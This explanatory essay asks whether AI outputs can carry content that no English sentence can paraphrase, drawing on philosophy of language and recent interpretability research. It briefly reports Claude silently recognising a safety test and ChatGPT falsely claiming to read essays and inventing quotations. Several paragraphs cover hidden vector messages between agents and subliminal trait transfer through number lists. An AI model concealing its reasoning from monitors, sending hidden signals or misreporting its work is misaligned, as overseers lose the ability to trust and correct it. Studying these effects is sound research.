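# Interpreting AI outputs that have no faithful English paraphrase

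## What does it mean to say that an AI's output has no English paraphrase?

An AI system's output has no English paraphrase when no English sentence means what the output means. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, which has long asked whether one language can express things that another cannot. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) applies it to AI with an imagined case. People in some community have begun to die younger, and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical and hospital records, weather data, economic indicators, crime reports, social media activity and GPS traces of traffic. The system isolates one factor as crucial. It flags some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of that factor.

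The factor may have an English name, perhaps that of a known parasite that thrives in certain weather. Or it may be a disease that no doctor has detected yet, which has no name, though doctors know roughly what sort of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever are interested in a harder case, in which the patients, the birds and the weather share something that shortens lives and cuts across "disease", "violence" and the rest of our categories. No English predicate (the part of a sentence that characterises a thing, such as "is malignant"), however long, would then match the system's category in meaning. The output could still be true and useful to the people who are dying.

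### Content, paraphrase and description

Content is what an output or an internal state represents, as distinct from the marks or numbers that carry it. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) compares a sock that Alan Turing wore with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The sock is not about anything, whereas the sentence is about a tower and a city, and is true if the tower stands in the city. Writing the sentence in Morse code changes the marks but keeps the content.

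An interpreter is anyone, human or machine, who tries to find out what an output means. A faithful paraphrase is a sentence in the interpreter's own language with exactly the same content as the output. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to almost exactly the same animals but differ in meaning, so an English phrase could fit every case that the lifespan system flags and still fail as a paraphrase. Translation matches expressions in two languages that have the same content, so it works only where both languages can express that content. Cappelen and Dever use the term "alien content" for content that human languages do not or cannot express.

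Unlike a paraphrase, a description of an expression's meaning doesn't need to have that meaning itself. A phrasebook entry explaining that English speakers use "ouch" to express pain is correct and helpful, but a person who reads the entry aloud isn't expressing pain. Similarly, one can say in English that the lifespan system has found a feature that these patients share with those birds and that shortens lives. That sentence describes the system's category, but "feature that these patients share with those birds" does not mean what the category means.

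### What counts as an output

Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that pass lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training process repeatedly adjusts a network's internal settings until its results score well on examples, without anyone writing down the rules it follows. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, computes with numbers, and produces text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the company's model Claude processes words as long lists of numbers before it produces words again. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text.

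A chain of thought is the text that a model writes while working towards its final answer. It can differ from what the model's activations represent, though the two are easy to confuse. In one case, Anthropic's researchers found signs in Claude's activations that it represented a safety test as a staged scenario, even though it never mentioned this suspicion in its written reasoning.

An AI's output can be a medical program's verdict on a mole, a credit program's number, a chatbot's sentence or a game-playing program's move. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished expert players with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that the move came from a general concept, some pattern on the board that humans had not thought of. The move itself may have content, or it may only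 result from internal states that do. The reasoning text in a chain of thought is also an output. For present purposes, a vector (a list of numbers) that one step of a computation passes to another also counts as an output. A language model ordinarily picks a word, which is then fed back in as input. In latent reasoning, as *SkillMem* (2026) describes it, a mapping turns the last layer's activation directly into the next input without picking a word.

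Separate models can also exchange vectors. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent knew which of ten slots in a table to look up but could not see the table. The other agent had the table but did not know the slot. They communicated only through messages of four vectors, each containing 128 numbers. The first agent gave the right code every time with the proper messages, 9.8% of the time with no messages, and never when the experimenters substituted messages from a different example. When the experimenters swapped an entry in the second agent's table, the first agent's answer changed to match.

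A human reader cannot read those vectors, but as far as the task required, they carried the number of a slot and then a code, both of which are easy to state in English. An output can therefore be unreadable even when its content is ordinary. The researchers had trained the channel for this job, so the result does not show that models left to themselves would develop such messages.

### Four situations that look alike

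Any of four obstacles can stop an interpreter from putting an output into English, and they are hard to tell apart from the outside.

In the mildest case, English lacks a word for something it can still describe. It has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, but Hewitt and colleagues describe it as warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in a social context. The Korean *jeong* needs a longer explanation, because "affection" alone leaves out that the feeling grows only over time and may mix love with hate. A missing word is still inconvenient, though a new word would fix that. Without "house", they point out, a speaker would have to describe the thing at every mention and could not coin "houseboat".

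In other cases a paraphrase may exist but be too long to use. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any concept may have a description in natural language, though it might be long and cumbersome. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) supplies a way to work out how long such descriptions can get. A property of a network's states at some point in its computation amounts to the set of states that have it, so a network with *N* possible states at that point has 2^*N* possible properties. Even a toy activation of two numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^32 possible states, about 4.3 billion. Specifying an arbitrary subset of them takes a yes or a no for each state, which comes to more than 500 megabytes, and for nearly all subsets no other encoding would be much shorter. Activations in real language models contain thousands of numbers, so most of their properties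 would take far more data to specify.

Pierucci and colleagues caution that nearly all of these subsets are arbitrary cuts that the model never uses. They reserve the word "representation" for an internal structure that tracks some regularity across contexts and makes a reproducible difference to what the model computes. The count does not show how many such structures, if any, need 500 megabytes to describe.

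An output might also have content that no English expression of any length can capture. Pierucci and colleagues offer a proof of sorts that such content exists. Suppose that activations can take infinitely many values, as mathematicians usually assume. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and all finite strings can be arranged in a single numbered list. By Cantor's theorem, no such list can cover all the subsets of an infinite set, so some properties of the network's states have no finite description in English, mathematics or computer code. Physical computers, however, store numbers with finite precision, so their set of states is finite, and one could in principle describe any property by listing all the states that have it.

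Because a computer has finitely many states, English could in principle list every state in which a system applies a category, but such a list is a poor substitute for a paraphrase. If somebody wrote out every activation on which the lifespan system flags a case, the doctors would know exactly when the system applies its category but would learn nothing about what the birds have in common with the patients. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a representation, which means being able to locate it, measure it and intervene on it, from interpreting it, which means stating in human concepts what it represents. The finiteness of computers guarantees only designation. Counting arguments can therefore neither establish nor rule out that trained models contain categories beyond English, which remains, as they say, an empirical question. Cappelen and Dever's lifespan example doesn't answer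 it, because they stipulate that the category lies beyond English.

The last possibility is that there is no content to paraphrase. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a man who insists that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because rocks mean things by the position of their quartz crystals. His claim fails because nothing about a crystal's position could explain why the rock represents snow rather than rain, or why it represents anything at all. Their character Alfred, an engineer, is similarly sceptical about AI. He regards a credit score as the end product of millions of calculations. He argues that a bank should heed the score because the software is reliable, but that the score itself means nothing. On his view, such outputs only cause people to take the right actions.

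Alfred's position is harder to dismiss than that of the rock's owner, and experiments on vector messages give it some support. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reports tests in which the experimenters replaced the message for the current example with one from another example, to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. In one of the regimes tested, the two effects were similar in size. Part of a vector's effect on the receiving model can therefore come from its presence rather than its content, so an output's influence is weak evidence that it has content. The swapped table entry in the experiment by Gazzaev and colleagues is better evidence, because the answer changed to match the particular fact that the experimenters had altered.

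### When the output is in English

An output in plain English seems to avoid these problems. In Cappelen and Dever's book, Lucie applies for a mortgage. Her bank uses a neural network called SmartCredit, which its developers trained on millions of old cases until its scores resembled those of human credit assessors. SmartCredit gives her 550 out of 1,000, and the bank turns her down. If the screen also read "Lucie is high risk", would the output mean that Lucie is high risk?

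The words an AI displays cannot by themselves establish what its output means, since someone may have attached them to the program as a label. Cappelen and Dever make the point with software that examines photographs of moles and prints the chance of malignancy. In their example, a programmer changes only the display, so that where the software used to print a high chance of malignancy, it now prints "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". The network is the same and still responds to moles, so it would be strange to conclude that the program has become very bad legal software.

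With SmartCredit the mismatch could be much harder to notice. Suppose the program judges bitcoin speculators badly, and is often highly confident that a risky one is safe or a safe one risky. Philosophers disagree about what fixes the meaning of an output, and Cappelen and Dever set up two accounts that differ only in how they penalise confident errors when matching a property to the program's results. On one account, "high risk" on the screen means high risk, while on the other it means being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk person who is not one. English can express that second category, though clumsily. But if the words on the screen can stand for a clumsy category, they can also stand for one that English cannot express, and the screen would look the same. Cappelen and Dever make the general point that a system could be using our words to express contents of its own. They do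 not think SmartCredit does this, and argue in the book that its output plausibly does denote high risk because of how its developers trained it.

Chatbots are a less clear case, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and their users read the output as English. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, hold that when Claude produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They argue partly that the usual complaints about chatbots presuppose this. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays. It replied that it was reading every word, and cited lines she had never written. We can call that reply false only if its words have their ordinary meaning. Other philosophers deny that chatbot text means anything, arguing that meaningful speech requires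 an intention to communicate and that chatbots have none.

Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument about what the sentence means. But they set aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and they expect questions about language and questions about systems to have different answers. The question about the system matters more to someone who wants to know what a model represents or what it is likely to do next, and the model's fluent English does not answer it. "Lucie is high risk" may have its usual English meaning even if the category that led the network to print it is not the one English speakers call "high risk".

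Can an interpreter recover the meaning of an output or internal state when no English sentence shares its content? If so, the interpreter will have a description of that meaning but no paraphrase. What can they then justifiably conclude about the model?

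## What makes a model's output mean one thing and not another?

An interpreter can recover what an output means only if some fact makes it mean that. Metasemantics explains which facts give an expression its meaning. These facts are easy to find for a simple program. Cappelen and Dever give a few lines of code that divide 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008, find no divisor, and print "5009 is a prime number". The printout means that 5009 is prime because to be prime is to have no such divisor. Nobody can give a similar explanation for SmartCredit, the imagined network that rejected Lucie's mortgage application. It has about 150,000 connections, and anyone who traces her data through them finds a lot of arithmetic but nothing recognisable as risk.

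Cappelen and Dever hold that the content of a system's output depends partly on the system's surroundings and history, a view philosophers call externalism. They therefore think a model's internals are the wrong place to look for what its output means. Similarly, a dollar bill's value depends on what people do with it, so studying its molecules or threads wouldn't explain why it is valuable. But theories of meaning disagree about which facts determine content.

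### Five theories and one credit verdict

The philosopher Paul Grice explained meaning by what speakers intend to communicate. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives an example of why intentions seem to matter. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, so her word "bat" must have meant the animal, and only her intention could have given it that meaning.

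SmartCredit presumably has no intentions, so on this theory "Lucie is high risk" means nothing unless it gets its meaning from the programmers, who intended the screen to report credit risk. That explanation works less well for the system that looked for the cause of shortened lives. Its programmers could intend it to report "whatever the system has found", but they could not intend it to report a category they had never thought of.

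David Lewis explained meaning by convention. In a passage that Eklund quotes in *AI and Alien Languages*, Lewis says that a population uses a language when its members try to utter only what is true in that language and tend to believe what others utter in it. SmartCredit can do neither. But the bank's staff and customers take part in the conventions of English, and they read the screen as English. If that is enough, the output means that Lucie is high risk, whatever happens inside the network. But then the output of the mole-checking software with the altered display would mean that its patients are guilty of murder, which is hard to accept.

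In Saul Kripke's theory, what a name refers to depends on its causal history. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because today's uses of the name go back through a chain of earlier uses to the man. A speaker can use the name to refer to him while knowing almost nothing about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report an example from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in which a student reads on an unreliable webpage that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her claim is about Peano, even though it was Gödel who proved it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models can refer in the same way, because they learn from text whose words already have a history of meaningful use. SmartCredit also has a suitable history, because it learned from the verdicts of human assessors who were judging risk. So "high risk" on its screen means high risk, even if that verdict is wrong about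 Lucie.

Other theories explain meaning by function. In Cappelen and Dever's example, a man's visual experience represents a snake, and not merely a thin patch of black, red and yellow, partly because human vision evolved where spotting snakes kept people alive. AI systems did not evolve, but they could get functions from their designers or from training, which keeps whatever settings score well. If SmartCredit's function is to pick out risky borrowers, its output again means high risk. Its exact function is hard to identify, however. The designers wanted it to detect risk, but training rewarded it for matching human assessors, so its function could equally be to predict the assessors' judgments.

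The last theory, which comes from Donald Davidson, assigns whatever meanings make the best rational sense of a speaker's perceptions and actions. SmartCredit has no perceptions or actions, but Cappelen and Dever suggest using its input and output data instead. To choose the best interpretation, they adapt Timothy Williamson's rule of maximising the speaker's knowledge rather than the number of true beliefs. In one example, Alex believes that faces reveal character. He looks at Bea and ascribes three qualities to her, all wrongly, while a stranger in New Zealand happens to have all three. Maximising true beliefs would make Alex's "she" refer to the stranger, whereas Williamson's rule makes it refer to Bea, because Alex can see her. Since people use AI systems to find things out, Cappelen and Dever instead maximise the knowledge of the human interpreters. For SmartCredit, that plausibly favours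 the interpretation "high risk". The rule is awkward for finding alien content because it favours contents that humans are able to know.

So several theories give the same answer about Lucie but different answers about the lifespan system. No human had labelled cases of the factor the system found, so its output can't get its meaning from earlier usage. But the output does have the function of finding whatever is shortening lives, and it can have that function whether or not English has a word for the answer. Of the five theories, the one based on function best supports the possibility of alien content.

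### Adapting the human theories or replacing them

In their book, Cappelen and Dever keep the existing theories but remove the parts that apply only to humans, so that a training history, for instance, can replace an evolutionary one. In their later paper, they consider whether AI might need a different metasemantics altogether. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, learned largely from web pages collected by the archive Common Crawl. Perhaps what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" depends on how the archive's software extracts and stores text.

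Without some limit, the second strategy would let the owner of the pet rock say that rocks have their own metasemantics. Cappelen and Dever explain the limit by analogy with recessions. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so a society that barters and has no money, banks or jobs could still have one, but everyone needing a haircut could not be a recession in any society. Similarly, if contents are truth conditions (the circumstances in which a sentence would be true), the facts that fix them must be able to explain why a sentence has these truth conditions and not others. Reacting differently to snow and to rain could explain that, but the crystals in the rock could not.

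This test assumes that we know what kind of thing the content is. When we aren't sure, they suggest asking what contents are for. On their account, a name's causal history fixes its reference because people use names to pass on information about distant things, and a causal chain suits that use.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is an obscure AI system built to guide the world economy. Someone proposes that the contents of its outputs are probability distributions over strategies for playing certain games. The proposal is based on the simulated games the system plays, by itself and with other systems, and on how stock indices react to its outputs. For Cappelen and Dever, the reason to call these distributions contents is that contents let us assess actions and changes of mind as rational or not. The system doesn't act or change its mind as a person does, but we can assess how well it guides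 the economy and prepares itself to spot opportunities. If reading its outputs as distributions over strategies makes the best sense of that assessment, the distributions function as contents.

The example shows how we could have reason to accept a very strange theory of meaning, but the standard looks too easy to meet. We can also assess a thermostat by how well it keeps a room warm, without needing to give its clicks a meaning. Cappelen and Dever's book suggests a stricter condition. They say that talk of content adds nothing for a calculator, because its circuits explain everything we want to know, but that it helps explain the complicated ways people behave. On this condition, the economic system would have contents only if talk of strategies explained something about its behaviour that its engineering did not.

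Eklund objects to how Cappelen and Dever organise the inquiry. They ask what makes a word mean what it does, then what makes that fact the one that matters, then what makes the second answer correct, and so on. They accept that this hierarchy has no end and see only a practical limit on how much of it humans can grasp. Eklund thinks the problem is more serious, because if the facts at each level depend on facts at the next, meaning rests on an endless chain of dependence, which many philosophers think is impossible. Eklund instead proposes a single general theory covering every possible language, from which the theories for particular languages follow as special cases. Williamson's rule would then be a candidate for the general theory rather than a fact one level up.

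Eklund also doubts that AI is needed to show that existing theories are too human. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that comes into existence by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so a theory that ties content to evolution implies that none of his thoughts are about anything. That is hard to believe of a creature so like us. The argument is easier to resist for AI, Eklund points out, since we may speak as if a system had contents merely because it is convenient.

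Eklund is right about the regress, but the correction requires little change to Cappelen and Dever's account, because they can move the question of what contents are for into the general theory. Swampman is a limited substitute for AI, since his thoughts would presumably have the same kinds of content as ours. We can use him to show that a theory is too narrow, but not to decide what an unfamiliar output means. Eklund agrees that AI is the more useful case for studying alien content.

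### The case that outputs mean nothing

Cappelen and Dever say they have not refuted those who regard all talk of AI content as a convenience. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and argue that the outputs of language models have no meaning at all. Words are only marks or sounds, which could carry any of endlessly many meanings. Conventions narrow these down, but a speaker still has to settle on one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which English it is.

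They require only that Sita has a concept of the animal and that a thought containing this concept causes her to speak, not that she has a conscious intention. They argue that language models lack even this. A model first splits text into chunks that often cut across words and gives "bat" the same numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. It is trained to predict the next chunk, and the same design works on brain scans and proteins. Against Mandelkern and Linzen, they cite Kripke's own condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others did. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor.

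Part of this argument rests on a poor description of the technology. "Bat" gets the same numbers in every context only at the first step. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding text, so the activation for "bat" in a passage about cricket differs from the one in a passage about caves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark that found structured representations of space and time in the model Llama 2. It also warns that information may be decodable from a representation without the model robustly using it. So the way language models process text does not rule out the kind of internal concept that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, though the models may not have it.

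Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue, independently of these details, that any set of numbers inside a model could be interpreted in endlessly many ways. That is true, but it is also true of the firing of neurons in Sita's brain. Something further must give her concepts their content, and we can ask whether a model has anything similar.

A milder sceptical view is that outputs have meaning, but only because readers supply it. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises Cowley (2025) as holding that outputs persuade because they are familiar, and that human use of language adds the meaning. "Lucie is high risk" would then mean what the bank's staff take it to mean. This view fits chatbots and credit scores reasonably well. But it rules out alien content from the start, because an output that no reader understood would mean nothing. It also leaves little room for all the readers of an output to be wrong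 about it.

### Information without content

Both sides can accept that outputs carry information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, because older trees have more of them, but the rings are not a statement about its age and cannot be false. By contrast, the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would keep its content and become false if someone moved the tower to Rome.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a trait to another through lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Experimenters instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The experimenters discard any answer that isn't purely numbers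 in the requested format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that this filter removed 23–38% of the number data in the original study. A second copy, the student, then trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction about owls. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

How often a student model picks up its teacher's trait depends heavily on the training. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all of its weights (its internal settings), and 87% of the time when training could adjust only a very small add-on called a LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a fragile by-product of such add-ons. In one of their tests, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its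 answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the opening instruction from its training was present and in about 13% when it was missing. Feng and colleagues corrected the main claim by showing that students without add-ons also pick up the trait when given far more data.

An output's meaning also depends on what the teacher and student models share. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers required both models to start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since shown that transfer can happen without shared starting weights, though sharing them helps a great deal. In experiments with small Pythia models, when teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did, with a median gain of 35 percentage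 points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the numbers carry meaning through learned associations, as they might if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should obscure learned associations but strengthen a signal that depends on accidental quirks the two models share. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in the other. They conclude that the numbers are meaningless in themselves and informative only to a model with the same quirks, though they tried only one version of the test, on two fairly small models.

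The signal has some structure, however. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that numbers from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green even more than its preference for emerald. In 508 of 900 comparisons, some related trait gained more than the teacher's own. If the numbers depended only on random quirks, we would have no reason to expect related traits to transfer together.

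*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. That shift makes the model talk about the animal and also biases its choice of numbers in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to reproduce the bias acquires roughly the same shift, and with it the fondness for the animal. When the experimenters removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Similar traits probably produce similar shifts, which would account for emerald and green. The explanation may not hold for every model, because Hadley and Gultepe could not reproduce the transfer from an instructed teacher with a single direction.

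On this account, the owl is represented in the activations of both models, and the numbers are a side effect. A test by Tang and colleagues supports this account. They replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies, and 40–92% of the transfer survived in the Pythia models, though only 5–36% did in another family. A student can also acquire a skill, which is neither true nor false and so can't be stated as a claim. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters by training on a more skilled teacher's answers to ordinary instructions.

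None of the five theories implies that the numbers are about owls. The teacher did not intend to mention owls, no convention links 823 to birds, and the history of the numeral "823" goes back to people counting things. An interpreter could make sense of the teacher's answer as just a list of numbers. It is also unclear what the hidden message would be. "I love owls", "owls are the best animals" and "love owls!" mean different things, and nothing in the experiments favours one over the others.

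The teacher's numbers could most easily come to have meaning under the theory that meaning depends on function. At present, the teacher favours certain numbers only by accident of how it was built. The agents that Gazzaev and colleagues trained to exchange vectors, by contrast, learned to send them because the vectors conveyed the right slot and code. If developers began to select teachers for how well their numbers passed on a trait, signalling that trait could become the numbers' function, and the same list might then mean something.

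## In what ways could a meaning fall outside English?

If an output does mean something, its meaning could fall outside English to very different degrees. The degree determines how much an English speaker can still say about it.

### Categories with no English word

In the mildest case, English lacks a predicate, such as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2040, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then.

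| Object | Observed before 2040? | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green emerald | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green emerald | No | Yes | No |
| Blue sapphire | Yes | No | No |
| Blue sapphire | No | No | Yes |

As the university handout *Goodman's new riddle of induction* points out, the definition of "grue" is clear. But the category is a bad guide to the future. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If this record supports "all emeralds are green", it seems to support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that emeralds first observed after 2040 will be blue.

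Eklund describes grue as seeming inherently disjunctive. Being grue seems to consist of two unrelated conditions joined by "or", and this is not a result of how English words it. However, how natural a category looks may depend on the vocabulary a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue and observed before 2040, or green and not) would have to define green as "grue if observed before 2040, and otherwise bleen", so green would look like the artificial category to them.

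English can paraphrase "grue" because Goodman defined it in English. A category that a system learned from data might have no such definition, and Eklund thinks that some possible predicates are so odd that people could not learn them in practice. Still, an English speaker who knows that an output is a predicate knows that it applies to some things and not to others, and can ask which. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn the category behind the shortened lifespans from examples, or find an English category similar enough to use instead.

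Eklund reserves the word "alien" for languages that differ from ours in structure, so English with "grue" added would still be an ordinary language.

### Unfamiliar parts of speech

A simple English sentence such as "Socrates is wise" combines a name with a predicate. Some languages that look very different still use familiar parts of speech. Eklund's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* mentions a language without nouns from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Its speakers report that the moon rose above the river by saying, roughly, "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". The sentence is odd, but it uses a verb, "mooned", and English has verbs too.

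The philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that nothing rules out sentences made entirely of expressions of one type. Peter Sullivan, in a passage that Eklund quotes, adds that such expressions would have to be very unlike ours. We cannot make a sentence from two names ("Socrates Plato") or from three nouns for qualities ("mortality senility wisdom"). Thought expressed in such sentences would have what Sullivan calls "a very different logical shape".

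Agustín Rayo has described a language of this sort, in which all symbols belong to one category and strings of symbols correspond to sets of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and one can represent a sentence's truth conditions as the set of worlds in which it is true. A toy code shows how this could work. Suppose the only open questions are whether it is raining and whether it is windy. There are four possible worlds: neither, rain only, wind only, and both. A string of four digits, one for each world in that order, can pick out any set of them, with 1 for a world in the set and 0 for a world outside it. "0111" is true in exactly the circumstances in which "It is raining or windy" is true, although none of its digits names anything or describes anything as rainy.

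An English speaker could state the truth conditions of such a string if English could describe the worlds in the set, but the English sentence would have a different structure. Whether it would be a faithful paraphrase depends on whether a sentence's structure is part of its content, which philosophers dispute.

Languages can differ in their structural resources. Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, gives the example of two standard languages of logic. Propositional logic only joins whole sentences, with words like "and" and "or". Predicate logic adds names, predicates and words like "all", which lets it express things that propositional logic cannot. A language built wholly from unfamiliar kinds of expression would be more radical than an addition to a familiar language. Eklund is inclined to believe that wholly unfamiliar languages are possible too, but grants that examples of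 additions don't prove it.

### Statements without truth conditions

Rayo's strings have ordinary truth conditions, but Cappelen and Dever suggest that GPT-3's outputs, if they mean anything, might not. An output's entire content could be a constraint on probabilities, such as the condition that rain be at least twice as probable as snow. A forecaster's opinions can meet or fail this condition, but the condition is not itself a claim about the weather that could be false. An output could also be an instruction to update the "scoreboard" that some theories of conversation use to track what participants take for granted. The instruction might be to delete everything that depended on a withdrawn claim.

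English can describe both of these contents, but the descriptions have truth conditions, since an output either imposes a given constraint or does not. They therefore report the content without expressing it, much as "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses. If the scoreboard recorded things we could not identify, even the report would be vague.

Contents without truth conditions may not be very exotic. Some philosophers, called expressivists, hold that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. Eklund thinks it would be stranger to find outputs that describe the world, like ordinary statements, but are judged by a standard other than truth, possibly provability. Mahant (2025), in a review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, explains that Eklund calls such a standard "truth*". David Lewis wrote that "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics".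 Eklund replies that this may hold for every familiar language without holding for every possible one. That reply is fair, but provability is not a very exotic example, since English has a word for it.

Eklund also retells a story by the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy. A visitor from Earth explains to a Martian that noun phrases refer to things and combine with verb phrases to form sentences, which are true or false. The Martian assumes that sentences must then combine with another kind of unit to form something bigger, which relates to the world in a third way, beyond reference and truth. The visitor protests that human languages stop at sentences, but it isn't obvious why every language would have to.

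### Maps and the sense of quantity

Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI that makes maps and may redesign its own methods. It adopts projections that seem less and less natural to people, represents space with an unfamiliar geometry, and merges spatial, temporal and political relations into a single layout. Eventually people might not recognise its products as maps, let alone be able to put them into words.

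But a strange format doesn't guarantee strange content. *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception* (Beck, 2023) distinguishes the format of a representation's vehicle, the medium that carries the content, from the format of the content. According to Mahant, Eklund's book argues that maps differ from sentences in their vehicle but may express the same propositions. For example, a map and a sentence can both convey that a church is north of a river. Showing that the AI's maps had alien content would require evidence beyond their odd appearance.

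Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, thinks there is evidence that animal thoughts fall outside English. He discusses Sarah, a chimpanzee who chose a stick for a person struggling to reach bananas and a key for a person stuck in a cage. The researchers concluded that Sarah had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge. Others objected, and hundreds of further studies have not ended the disagreement. Beck thinks the disagreement persists because we translate sentences largely by translating their words, and animal thoughts have no parts that match our words.

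Beck compares the problem to translating the *Mona Lisa* into words. "A woman smirking slyly" is accurate but fits countless other smirks. A list of the colour at every point would be precise enough to reproduce the painting, but it wouldn't describe what the painting depicts. Similarly, a list of every activation on which the lifespan system flags a case would be enough to reproduce the flags, but it wouldn't explain what they mean.

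People and many animals have a sense of quantity that lets them estimate amounts without counting. *Architecture of higher thought* (2020) describes a system that can tell two collections apart only when the ratio between them is large enough, roughly in line with Weber's law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that Beck has used pigeons' ability to compare quantities to argue that some mental content is not conceptual.

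The argument relies on Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which Beck (2011) examined in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Suppose that a pigeon can tell 20 pecks from 30, and 21 from 31, but not 20 from 21. Putting its thoughts into English as "20 is fewer than 30" and "21 is fewer than 31" implies that it has concepts of 20, 21 and being fewer. It should then be able to think that 20 is fewer than 21, but it can't. So the English sentences attribute the wrong thoughts to the pigeon.

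Beck's general principle is that the contents we attribute to a thinker should mirror that thinker's abilities. We use fractions to measure temperature because there is always another temperature between any two, but whole numbers are enough for numbering a basketball team's shirts. Likewise, contents built like sentences suit a thinker that can recombine concepts freely, which a pigeon estimating a number of pecks cannot do.

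One could reply that the pigeon has blurry concepts, such as "about twenty", that do recombine. The argument also depends on pigeons being unable to compare 20 with 21, and that inability may not be absolute. Beck quotes the psychologists Justin Halberda and Darko Odic, who hold that observers would in theory beat chance on any difference, however small, given enough trials. If the same is true of pigeons, they can have the supposedly missing thought, but only very unreliably. These replies weaken the claim that pigeons think in a wholly different format, but they don't supply an exact paraphrase, because "about twenty" leaves out the gradual decline in the pigeon's reliability as two amounts get closer. Beck concludes that we can approximate an animal's thoughts in English but cannot state them precisely.

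### Two tests for a supposed example

Eklund asks two questions about any supposedly alien language. The first is whether it is a system of representation at all. Anyone can invent strings and pair them with sets of possible worlds, but the pairing alone does not show that Rayo's strings represent anything, just as it would not show that the crystals in the pet rock do.

The second question is whether the language is really different or only looks different. A language with sentences like "Socrates Plato" may only look different. If a community's convention is that writing one name before another means the first person taught the second, then "Socrates Plato" means that Socrates taught Plato. Similarly, "mortal senile wise" could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. Each sentence contains only one type of expression, but its meaning is familiar. These examples don't refute Sullivan,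 who had in mind expressions quite unlike names, but they do show that a single type of expression isn't enough to make a language alien.

Eklund calls the general worry the disguise objection. If someone explains a supposedly alien sentence in English, a critic can say that it was an ordinary sentence in disguise. If they explain it in alien terms, the critic can doubt that it means anything. But an explainer would face this dilemma whether or not alien languages were possible. The dilemma makes such languages hard to exhibit, as Eklund says, but it is not a strong argument that there are none.

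### Three ways to settle the hard cases

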